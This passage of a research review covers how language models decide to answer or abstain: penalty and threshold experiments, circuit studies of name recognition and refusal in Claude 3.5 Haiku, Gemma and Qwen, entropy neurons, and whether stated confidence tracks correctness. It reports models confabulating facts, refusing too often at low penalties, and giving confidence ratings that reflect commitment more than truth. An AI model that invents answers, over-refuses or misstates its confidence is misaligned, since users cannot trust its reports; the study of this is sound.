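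Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, the separate calls raised GPT-4o's average score per question from −3.21 to −0.05, and the six-model average from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt hardly helped. Even with separate calls, the models would have scored higher by refusing everything. At low penalties, the separate calls made them refuse too often.

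In some of their explanations, the models don't calculate the expected score. At a confidence of 0.95 and a penalty of 8, answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. In one sampled explanation, a model calculated this and chose to answer. In another, a model noted the same confidence and payoffs but concluded, without doing the calculation, that the potential loss outweighed the gain.

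### Newer models with the threshold in the prompt

Four leading models of late 2025 abstain more when the stakes rise, provided that the prompt also gives the confidence threshold for answering. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The prompt stated the credit for abstaining and told the model to abstain if its confidence was below the matching threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. In another condition, the prompt told the model always to give its best guess. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

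The extra abstentions were also selective, at least for some models. Kalai and colleagues scored answers with a penalty of 1 for each error, whether or not the prompt stated this rule. Stating it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. If these models had withheld more answers at random, their scores would have moved towards zero. Their accuracy when told to guess was almost the same as with no rule, so better answers are unlikely to explain the gain. Gemini 3 Pro gained much less, from 0.43 to 0.46.

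The models still didn't cut back enough on answering. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. They also didn't use information that could have helped them decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Some of that gain comes from the second answer, which a model deciding after one attempt doesn't have.

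### Rewards, wording and wagers

Models can also abstain selectively when they are told how answers will be scored but given no confidence threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and deducted 1 for a wrong answer. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, which mostly asks about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, compared with 97% under a plain prompt. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. A program that withheld the same number of answers, starting with those of lowest stated confidence, did slightly better for this model but not for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

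Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining was the strongest of their levers, and it had far more effect than the penalty for errors. This is partly what a rational model would do. If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one costs $\beta$ and abstaining earns $\gamma$, the threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With the original payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 1.4/2, or 0.70. Raising the reward for abstaining by 0.2 moves this threshold to 0.80, while raising the penalty for a wrong answer by 0.2 moves it only to 0.73.

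*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and varied both the penalty and the instruction about abstaining. The wording of the instruction mattered more than the size of the penalty. But a right answer was worth 4 points and the penalties were only 0.5, 1 and 2, so the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile rose only from 0.11 to 0.33. Even a model that followed this threshold exactly might have changed few of its decisions.

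In betting experiments, the model chooses how much to risk. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models bet an invented currency on whether six other models had answered 100 maths and logic questions correctly. Larger bets were right more often, at about 99% for bets of 40,000 coins or more and about 74% for bets under 1,000. But the models were judging other models' answers, and a bet may be just another way of stating confidence, so the experiment does not test whether a model holds back its own answer when the penalty for an error rises.

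### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues made models compute the threshold, while Kumaran and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues supplied it. This difference may explain some of the conflict between their results, but Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that supplying the threshold is not enough to make models follow it. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% for one version, models answered at a higher threshold after declining at a lower one. This could not happen if a model's confidence were fixed and it applied the threshold correctly.

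Adding one line of instruction changed abstention much more than raising the threshold did. When Moon told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Abstention had little room to rise from such a high level, but it also barely changed in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions.

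Moon also removed the need to estimate confidence. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to submit it. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt didn't include a question, similar to the contrast between questions and gambles in Wu and colleagues' study. Some models' decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test does not completely isolate the threshold. Still, the results suggest that small models have trouble applying a threshold even when they don't have to derive it or estimate their confidence.

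An outside program could apply a confidence threshold. Moon took each model's P(True), rescaled it using labelled questions, and gave the model's answer only when the result was above the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the program answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. The models' self-assessments could therefore support a policy that the models themselves did not follow. But the rescaling did not always transfer between datasets. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than always abstaining.

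| Study | Models | Questions | What the prompt gives | When stakes or threshold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Hard and easy reasoning questions | Penalty only | Abstention almost flat |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four, including GPT-4o | Four-option factual questions | Threshold only | Abstention rises, but not at the right point |
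| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models of late 2025 | Short factual questions | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Abstention rises, but too little |
| Moon | Small open models | Short factual questions | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Abstention flat or slightly lower |

Model size or ability probably explains much of the difference between Kalai and colleagues' results and Moon's, since the prompts were nearly the same. It is a weaker explanation for the results of RiskEval, whose models include smaller relatives of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

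GPT-5 mini shows that models in RiskEval can abstain. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt had no scoring rule and 1.5% when told to guess. Wang and colleagues' prompt first asked for "your best answer", which may have worked like an instruction to guess. Another version of their prompt told models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low. This had almost no effect, but the prompt still asked for the best answer and gave no threshold. Kumaran and colleagues' results with Gemma also suggest that wording matters, since the model followed the threshold only after they reworded the prompt.

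The missing threshold, the request for a best answer and the type of question could each explain RiskEval's flat abstention rates. Adding the threshold to Wang and colleagues' prompt, with the same models and questions, would test whether its absence contributes. Training on the penalty is another possible remedy, but *Abstention as an Action* (2026) warns that it can push a model towards answering nothing.

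## How recognising a name leads a model to answer or decline

Tests with penalties and thresholds show when a model declines, but not which parts of the network push it towards answering or declining. Circuit studies look for those parts. The best-studied case is a question about a person, film or place, where the choice depends partly on whether the model recognises the name.

### Features and attribution graphs

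Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, as Basu and colleagues did in the clinical triage study, to find simpler components. It learns to rebuild a model's activation vector $x$ from a large set of fixed directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each direction is a feature, and $a_j$ is how active it is, which is zero for most features at any moment. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also use it to steer the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did with a direction based on confidence margins.

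An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers approximated part of Haiku with a network of 30 million features, then traced which active features raised or lowered others and the output. Each graph describes this approximation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, which the researchers tested by changing the features in Haiku itself. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

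### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out names in between.

They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. To find features that separated the two for all four kinds of name, they scored each feature by its weakest separation across the four kinds and picked the highest scorers. One of these was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

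The researchers found the features in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and tested them in the chat model, which had also been trained to decline questions it could not answer. Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could produce output along the unknown-name feature's direction. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. These results suggest that chat training built on the base model's existing ability to recognise names.

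The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Some of these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-name feature increased it. Adding the unknown-name feature might therefore make a model decline partly by impairing its retrieval of facts, not only by changing an estimate of what it knows.

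### The same features at natural strength

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding vectors about twice the size of the whole activation vector. A change that large could affect the model in ways that the feature normally doesn't. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility on the same two features in Gemma 2 2B.

The original steering still worked, raising refusals on unknown names from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A value far beyond that range raised them by 12 points. (The original steering had a larger effect partly because it also changed the tokens after the name.)

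Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Besides the two features, they tested a broader direction in each model, the average difference between its activations for known and unknown names. Without a swap, Gemma declined 27.7 points more often when the name was unknown, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 44.8 points more often. The table shows how much of that gap each swap reproduced or removed.

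| Value swapped at the name | Known name given the unknown name's value: share of difference reproduced | Unknown name given the known name's value: share of difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, broader direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, broader direction | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two single features had any effect statistically distinguishable from zero. The broader directions had much larger effects, so recognition probably does influence refusals, but the published features account for little of that influence. In Llama, the direction alone nearly reproduced the difference, yet removing it changed little, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information.

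A further test casts doubt on whether the known-name feature helps Gemma retrieve facts. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", rather than a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the common name into the alias prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature's value recovered none of it.

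### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a fuller mechanism. When Haiku had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat format, it made up an answer, pickleball. In a chat, it said it could find no definitive record of an athlete with that name. The researchers' explanation for this difference also covers one kind of invented answer.

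1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. The inputs that activate them are present in chats generally, so the researchers infer that declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name adds to this tendency. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Other features push the model to name a sport, but they are too weak to win.
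3. A familiar name suppresses the default. Features related to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".
4. A familiar name can also suppress the default when the model lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous deep-learning paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan.

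The researchers then changed these features in the model.

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a reply such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
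| A paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Invents a paper |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Strongly suppress "known" features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy result is the most informative because an intervention reversed an error that Haiku had made on its own. The interventions failed to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, which suggests that the account is incomplete, and Lindsey and colleagues accept that they have found only part of the mechanism. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, the same problem Che and Li found in Gemma. The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, so it shows that such a circuit can exist but not how often it determines whether Haiku answers.

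Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says such errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case is different because Haiku had information about Karpathy's field, which made its wrong answer plausible, but lacked the particular fact in the question.

### Models that seem to answer by default

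Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. Of 784 questions, Qwen answered 235 correctly, gave fluent but wrong answers (confabulations) to 402, and declined 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got 102 of them wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on recent dates than on doubt about the answer.

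Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that distinguish refusals from wrong answers at the end of the prompt, and chose feature 2191 for a causal test. This feature promotes the word "As", which begins Qwen's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. Kazei then took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and added the feature to the activations, scaled to about half their size. In all 30 cases, the most likely first word became one that opens a refusal.

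But only about a third of the full replies turned into refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to decline but then answered. Starting the reply with the refusal's opening words, without changing any activations, had about the same effect. Feature 2191 therefore seems to control how the reply begins rather than whether the model ends up declining.

Steering in the opposite direction, with a probe that separated refusals from wrong answers, turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing refusals did not uncover hidden knowledge. At least 93% of originally correct answers stayed correct.

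Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal, the reverse of the explanation given for Haiku. The obscure questions are weak evidence for this. One asks who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, and the Oscars are familiar enough that mentioning them could suppress a default refusal, just as Karpathy's name did. Results on PopQA, whose questions are mostly obscure, are more persuasive. If unfamiliar names left a default refusal in place, Qwen should have declined often, but it declined only 1.7% of the questions, compared with 62.9% for Llama 3.2 3B.

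The internal evidence is less conclusive. Kazei found no feature that marks confabulation, but the search covered only one autoencoder, at the model's last layer. That autoencoder's features captured only about half of the variation in the activations, and a default refusal that earlier layers had suppressed might leave no trace at the last layer. Kazei's results therefore limit how far the Haiku account generalises, but do not show that it is wrong about Haiku.

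Kazei also says that Gemma 2, like Haiku, declines by default. Ferrando and colleagues' results do not establish this, and Che and Li found that Gemma 2 2B normally declined only a third of questions about unknown names. Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how readily they decline. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a correct description 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma about 3%.

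In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each component of ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, favoured words that begin an answer over words that begin a refusal. The push towards answering built up through most of the layers, and the main push towards declining came in the last fifth. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions.

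This resembles a default of answering that is corrected late, but the component labels are misleading. Removing the components that the researchers call "commitment-promoting" mainly turned refusals into answers, the opposite of what that label implies. The questions were also unanswerable for reasons such as a missing document, so the study provides little evidence about name recognition.

### Neurons that spread out the probabilities

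Some neurons lower a model's confidence in its next token without pushing it towards a refusal. They are called entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the output distribution. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied them in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Before a model computes its logits, it normalises the final activation vector $x$ by dividing it by a measure of its size, $s$. A matrix $W_U$ then converts the result into logits. Leaving out some constants,

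$$z = \frac{W_U x}{s}$$

An entropy neuron adds a vector $n$ in a direction that $W_U$ almost ignores, so $W_U n \approx 0$. The addition barely affects the numerator, but it increases the size from $s$ to $s'$:

$$z' = \frac{W_U (x+n)}{s'} \approx \frac{s}{s'}\, z$$

All the logits shrink by the same factor. This is temperature scaling with $T = s'/s$, carried out inside the model.

Suppose the first word of an answer has a logit of 4, "I" (as in "I don't know") has a logit of 2, and every other word has negligible probability. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If an entropy neuron doubles $s$, the logits halve to 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The answer's first word is still the most likely, so a system that always picks the top token would still answer. A system that samples tokens according to their probabilities would decline more often, but with a realistic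 vocabulary it would also choose wrong words more often.

To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to their average activity while holding the normalisation fixed. Fixing the normalisation removed much of the entropy neurons' effect but did not significantly change the effect of randomly chosen neurons.

In another experiment, GPT-2 read passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. It predicted the repeated text with high confidence, and one entropy neuron became more active and lowered that confidence. Limiting the neuron to its average activity from the first reading reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, making them more confident. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but reduced it on confident mistakes. The neuron regulates output confidence and could improve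 calibration, but it does not by itself determine whether the model answers or abstains.

### Is recognition a form of confidence?

Recognising a name is a kind of monitoring, because it gives a rough estimate of whether the model has learned anything about the subject, but it differs from confidence in an answer. These models process text from left to right, so in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the activations at the film's name cannot depend on the words that follow. They are the same whether those words call for the director or for a fact the model has never learned. When the question comes before the name, the activations could reflect both the question and the name, but Ferrando and colleagues selected their features for knowledge of the subject in general.

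Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured name recognition and answer correctness separately in four Polish models. The models' activations separated well-known names from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. Right and wrong answers about well-known names were harder to separate, though a probe still reached 0.93. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that detection methods performed much worse on errors that came from strong but false associations with a subject, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.69 for a Llama model. Those errors resemble the Karpathy case, in which the subject is familiar, so recognition is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

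Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate feature more closely related to confidence. They compared an earlier Gemma chat model's activations just before it answered questions it had attempted, and the feature distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was active on statements that something was unknown or undisclosed. They did not test whether changing it affects refusals.

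Recognition can be wrong. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names.

A model can also decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the square root of 27 correctly under its usual instructions. When told to act as a preschool student, it said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Features for speaking as a child and a feature for hard problems had together boosted the "I don't know" features. The hard-problem feature was also active when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly, so it was not enough to cause a refusal on its own.

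## What a stated confidence reports

Recognising a name can make a model more likely to attempt an answer, and this happens before there is an answer to judge. When a model rates an answer it has already given, it could use more information, including how well the answer fits the question. Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, so these ratings are often the only confidence measure available to users. Their value depends on when the model forms them and whether they track the truth of the answer or only the model's readiness to stand by it.

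### When the model forms its rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. The model might work out a rating only when a prompt asks for one, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might evaluate its answer as soon as it finishes answering, store the result and retrieve it when asked.

The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma 3 27B's own earlier answer, a line break, a list of ten confidence classes and, finally, the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has processed the answer but not the request for a rating. Any evaluation at that point therefore cannot be a response to the request. The model produces the rating at the final colon.

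The researchers first steered Gemma along the difference between its average activations for 25 correct answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance". Because all 50 answers were correct, this direction could not simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. The effect at the final colon peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, although a probe could decode confidence from the activations there too.

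Patching tests whether the information at one position is enough to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. At the line break in layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, compared with −1% at the next token. To test whether the line break is necessary, they left the answer intact and replaced only the line break's activations with an average (noising). This only partly disrupted the ratings.

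The researchers swapped activations between questions to test whether the line break holds only the content of the answer, from which later layers work out a rating. Giving a confidently answered question the line-break activations from a doubtful one lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised the doubtful one's rating. Both shifts peaked at layer 26 and were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings.

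Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention between tokens, one connection at a time across 12 neighbouring layers. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control | None |
| Final colon reading the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
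| Line break reading the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers fits the second hypothesis, in which information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But in the longer prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could read the answer, and 40% still changed when only the line break could read it, so tokens after the line break also contribute by reading the answer directly. Many of these tokens belong to the instructions about confidence, so part of the evaluation could happen after the request. Kumaran and colleagues regard stored confidence as the dominant pathway, but not the only one.

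Gemma was also reading its answer in a new prompt, not writing it. The researchers point out that a model's activations are the same in both cases, but this is true only if the preceding text is the same. Their prompt introduced the answer as one the model had "previously provided", and that wording could itself lead Gemma to evaluate the answer.

The results partly carried over to Magistral Small, a Mistral model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the line break changed its ratings, but noising there did not. This is probably because the reasoning text holds the same information, so the model doesn't need the copy at the line break.

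### Richer than token probabilities, but no more accurate

The answer's token probabilities predicted Gemma's stated confidence poorly, which suggests that the rating does not only repeat them. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer also had no effect, although the activations there produce the probabilities of the answer's first word. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating is second-order, a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

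A separate evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. Whatever the extra 38% contains, it did not make the ratings better than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The model answers a question. In a separate call, it is given its answer and rates its confidence. In another call, it is given the answer again and chooses either to commit, which shows the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know". The rating prompt does not mention this choice.

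Each measure of confidence can then predict two things about the same answer: whether it is right, and whether the model will withhold it. The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the chance that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds. A positive gap means that confidence predicts whether the model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

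The table shows results for four models that answered SimpleQA questions without reasoning first. The questions were in the multiple-choice form that the four-phase abstention study used. The ratings use the ten confidence classes, and the log-probability confidence is calibrated.

| Model | Rating: correctness | Rating: abstention | Gap | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention | Gap |
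|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | +0.23 | 0.623 | 0.765 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | +0.26 | 0.663 | 0.635 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | +0.12 | 0.742 | 0.845 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | +0.10 | 0.734 | 0.673 | −0.06 |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the gaps were +0.05 to +0.18 for the ratings and −0.05 to +0.02 for log-probability confidence. Four reasoning models also took these two tests, as well as SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and HLE (the hardest test in RiskEval). One of the four was Qwen 3 235B again, with its reasoning switched on. The gap for their ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on HLE, at −0.08.

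The gap did not depend on the cautious wording of the abstention prompt. Without that wording, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, and the gap for its ratings rose slightly, to +0.18.

The two measures differ less consistently than the averages suggest. GPT-4o's log-probability confidence also had a clear gap on SimpleQA, and it predicted abstention better than the ratings did. The design of the comparison also favours the ratings. The rating and decision prompts are identical up to the end of the answer, so the model's activations are the same to that point. Log-probability confidence comes from a different prompt, in which the model has not yet chosen. Some of the ratings' advantage in predicting the decision may therefore come from asking two similar questions about the same text.

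### A threshold or a separate disposition?

A positive gap can arise even when a rating measures only the chance of being right. In the 100-question example, confidence is purely an estimate of correctness, is perfectly calibrated, and has an AUROC of 0.81 for correctness. If the model withholds exactly the 50 answers with confidence 0.3, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, so the gap is +0.19. The gap arises because a confidence threshold fully determines whether the model abstains, whereas even a good estimate is sometimes wrong about the answer.

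Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of the rating $V$. In both, the model abstains when $V$ falls below a threshold, and $T$ is a signal that tracks the truth:

$$\text{Account 1: } V = T + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad \text{Account 2: } V = T + D$$

$D$ is a disposition to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for $T$, removed the part of the ratings it could predict, and tested the residual. Kumaran predicted that the residual would be unrelated to both abstention and correctness under Account 1, and that it would predict abstention but not correctness under Account 2.

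The results matched Account 2. Across eight combinations of model and test, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Kumaran also ran the reverse analysis, removing from log-probability confidence what the ratings could predict. The remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63), so the models' decisions also reflect some evidence about correctness that their ratings leave out.

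However, the test does not separate the two accounts as stated. If the model abstains when $V$ is below a threshold, the noise in $V$ affects both the decision and the rating, so the residual would predict abstention but not correctness under Account 1 too. The prediction for Account 1 holds only if the noise enters the rating alone, after the model has decided. The residual analysis rules out that version, in which the rating is a noisy copy of the signal behind the decision. It does not show whether the ratings and decisions share a disposition to commit or the same mistakes about what is true.

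Koriat and Goldsmith's students show how shared mistakes produce this pattern. On the deceptive questions, they volunteered the answers they were confident in, although their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A student who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will volunteer that answer and give it a high confidence rating, which is still an honest estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and claims only that the ratings are organised more around commitment than correctness.

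### Evidence from activations

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer. At layer 38, a probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. At the end of the question, before Gemma had chosen an answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the information about the decision emerges once there is an answer to evaluate.

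The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma's activations should contain most of what determines its decision, because the same network produces that decision from nearly the same text. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts that Gemma may never have learned. Decisions would therefore be easier to decode than correctness even in a model that was only estimating correctness.

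Steering gives more direct evidence about what influences the decision. Kumaran built one direction from answers with high and low ratings, $v_V$, and another from answers with high and low log-probability confidence, $v_L$. The two overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so Kumaran removed the overlap:

$$v_V^{\perp} = v_V - (v_V \cdot \hat{v}_L)\,\hat{v}_L$$

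Here $\hat{v}_L$ is $v_L$ scaled to length 1. Subtracting $v_V^{\perp}$ at the end of the decision prompt made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Adding it reduced abstention slightly, but Gemma 4 normally abstained on only 15% of questions, so there was little room for a larger reduction. The matching direction for log-probability confidence, with the overlap removed, also changed abstention.

So something that distinguishes high ratings from low ones, other than the direction for log-probability confidence, can affect whether Gemma 4 commits. It could be a disposition to commit or an error in the model's estimate of the truth, and steering does not show which. Kumaran compared the steered model with the unsteered one but not with one steered by a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how specific the effect is. Kumaran claims that the rating and the decision draw on a shared internal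 state. The experiment does not show that the rating itself causes the decision.

On either account, a rating can closely match the model's behaviour but poorly predict whether its answers are correct. Gemma 4's ratings on SimpleQA predicted its decisions with an AUROC of 0.80 but identified correct answers barely better than chance. This also explains why verbal confidence in the four-phase study helped to predict abstention although it hardly predicted correctness. A close match under one prompt also does not mean that a model adjusts to stakes, since RiskEval's models kept answering as the penalty rose.

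### Information that does not reach the rating

If a model's confidence ratings poorly predict whether its answers are correct, the model may lack better information or may fail to use it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that it fails to use it. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would solve a problem across 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions and the second explained 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

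A cosine near zero is not enough to show this. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe reads the first while the other reads the second. The probes' directions are at right angles, but their outputs are identical. The cosine also depended on how the researchers defined a direction. It rose to 0.26 when they subtracted average activations instead of training probes.

That similarity became strongly negative, at −0.63, when a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with assessing it. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started either task. The instruction to solve the problem may still have changed the activations.

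They then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. For each problem, the probe estimated the model's chance of success. While the model stated its confidence, the researchers steered it by the amount that had, on average, produced a rating matching that estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B.

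The improvement shows that the activations held a better estimate of accuracy than the one the models stated. It does not show that the models could use that estimate themselves, because the probe learned it from graded answers and the steering made the models state it. The probe also used only the problem, so much of its estimate may reflect how hard the problem looks.

A similar mismatch can appear in a model's wording when it gives no number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the decisiveness of reasoning models' wording with their internal confidence. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, changed the models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisively they wrote.

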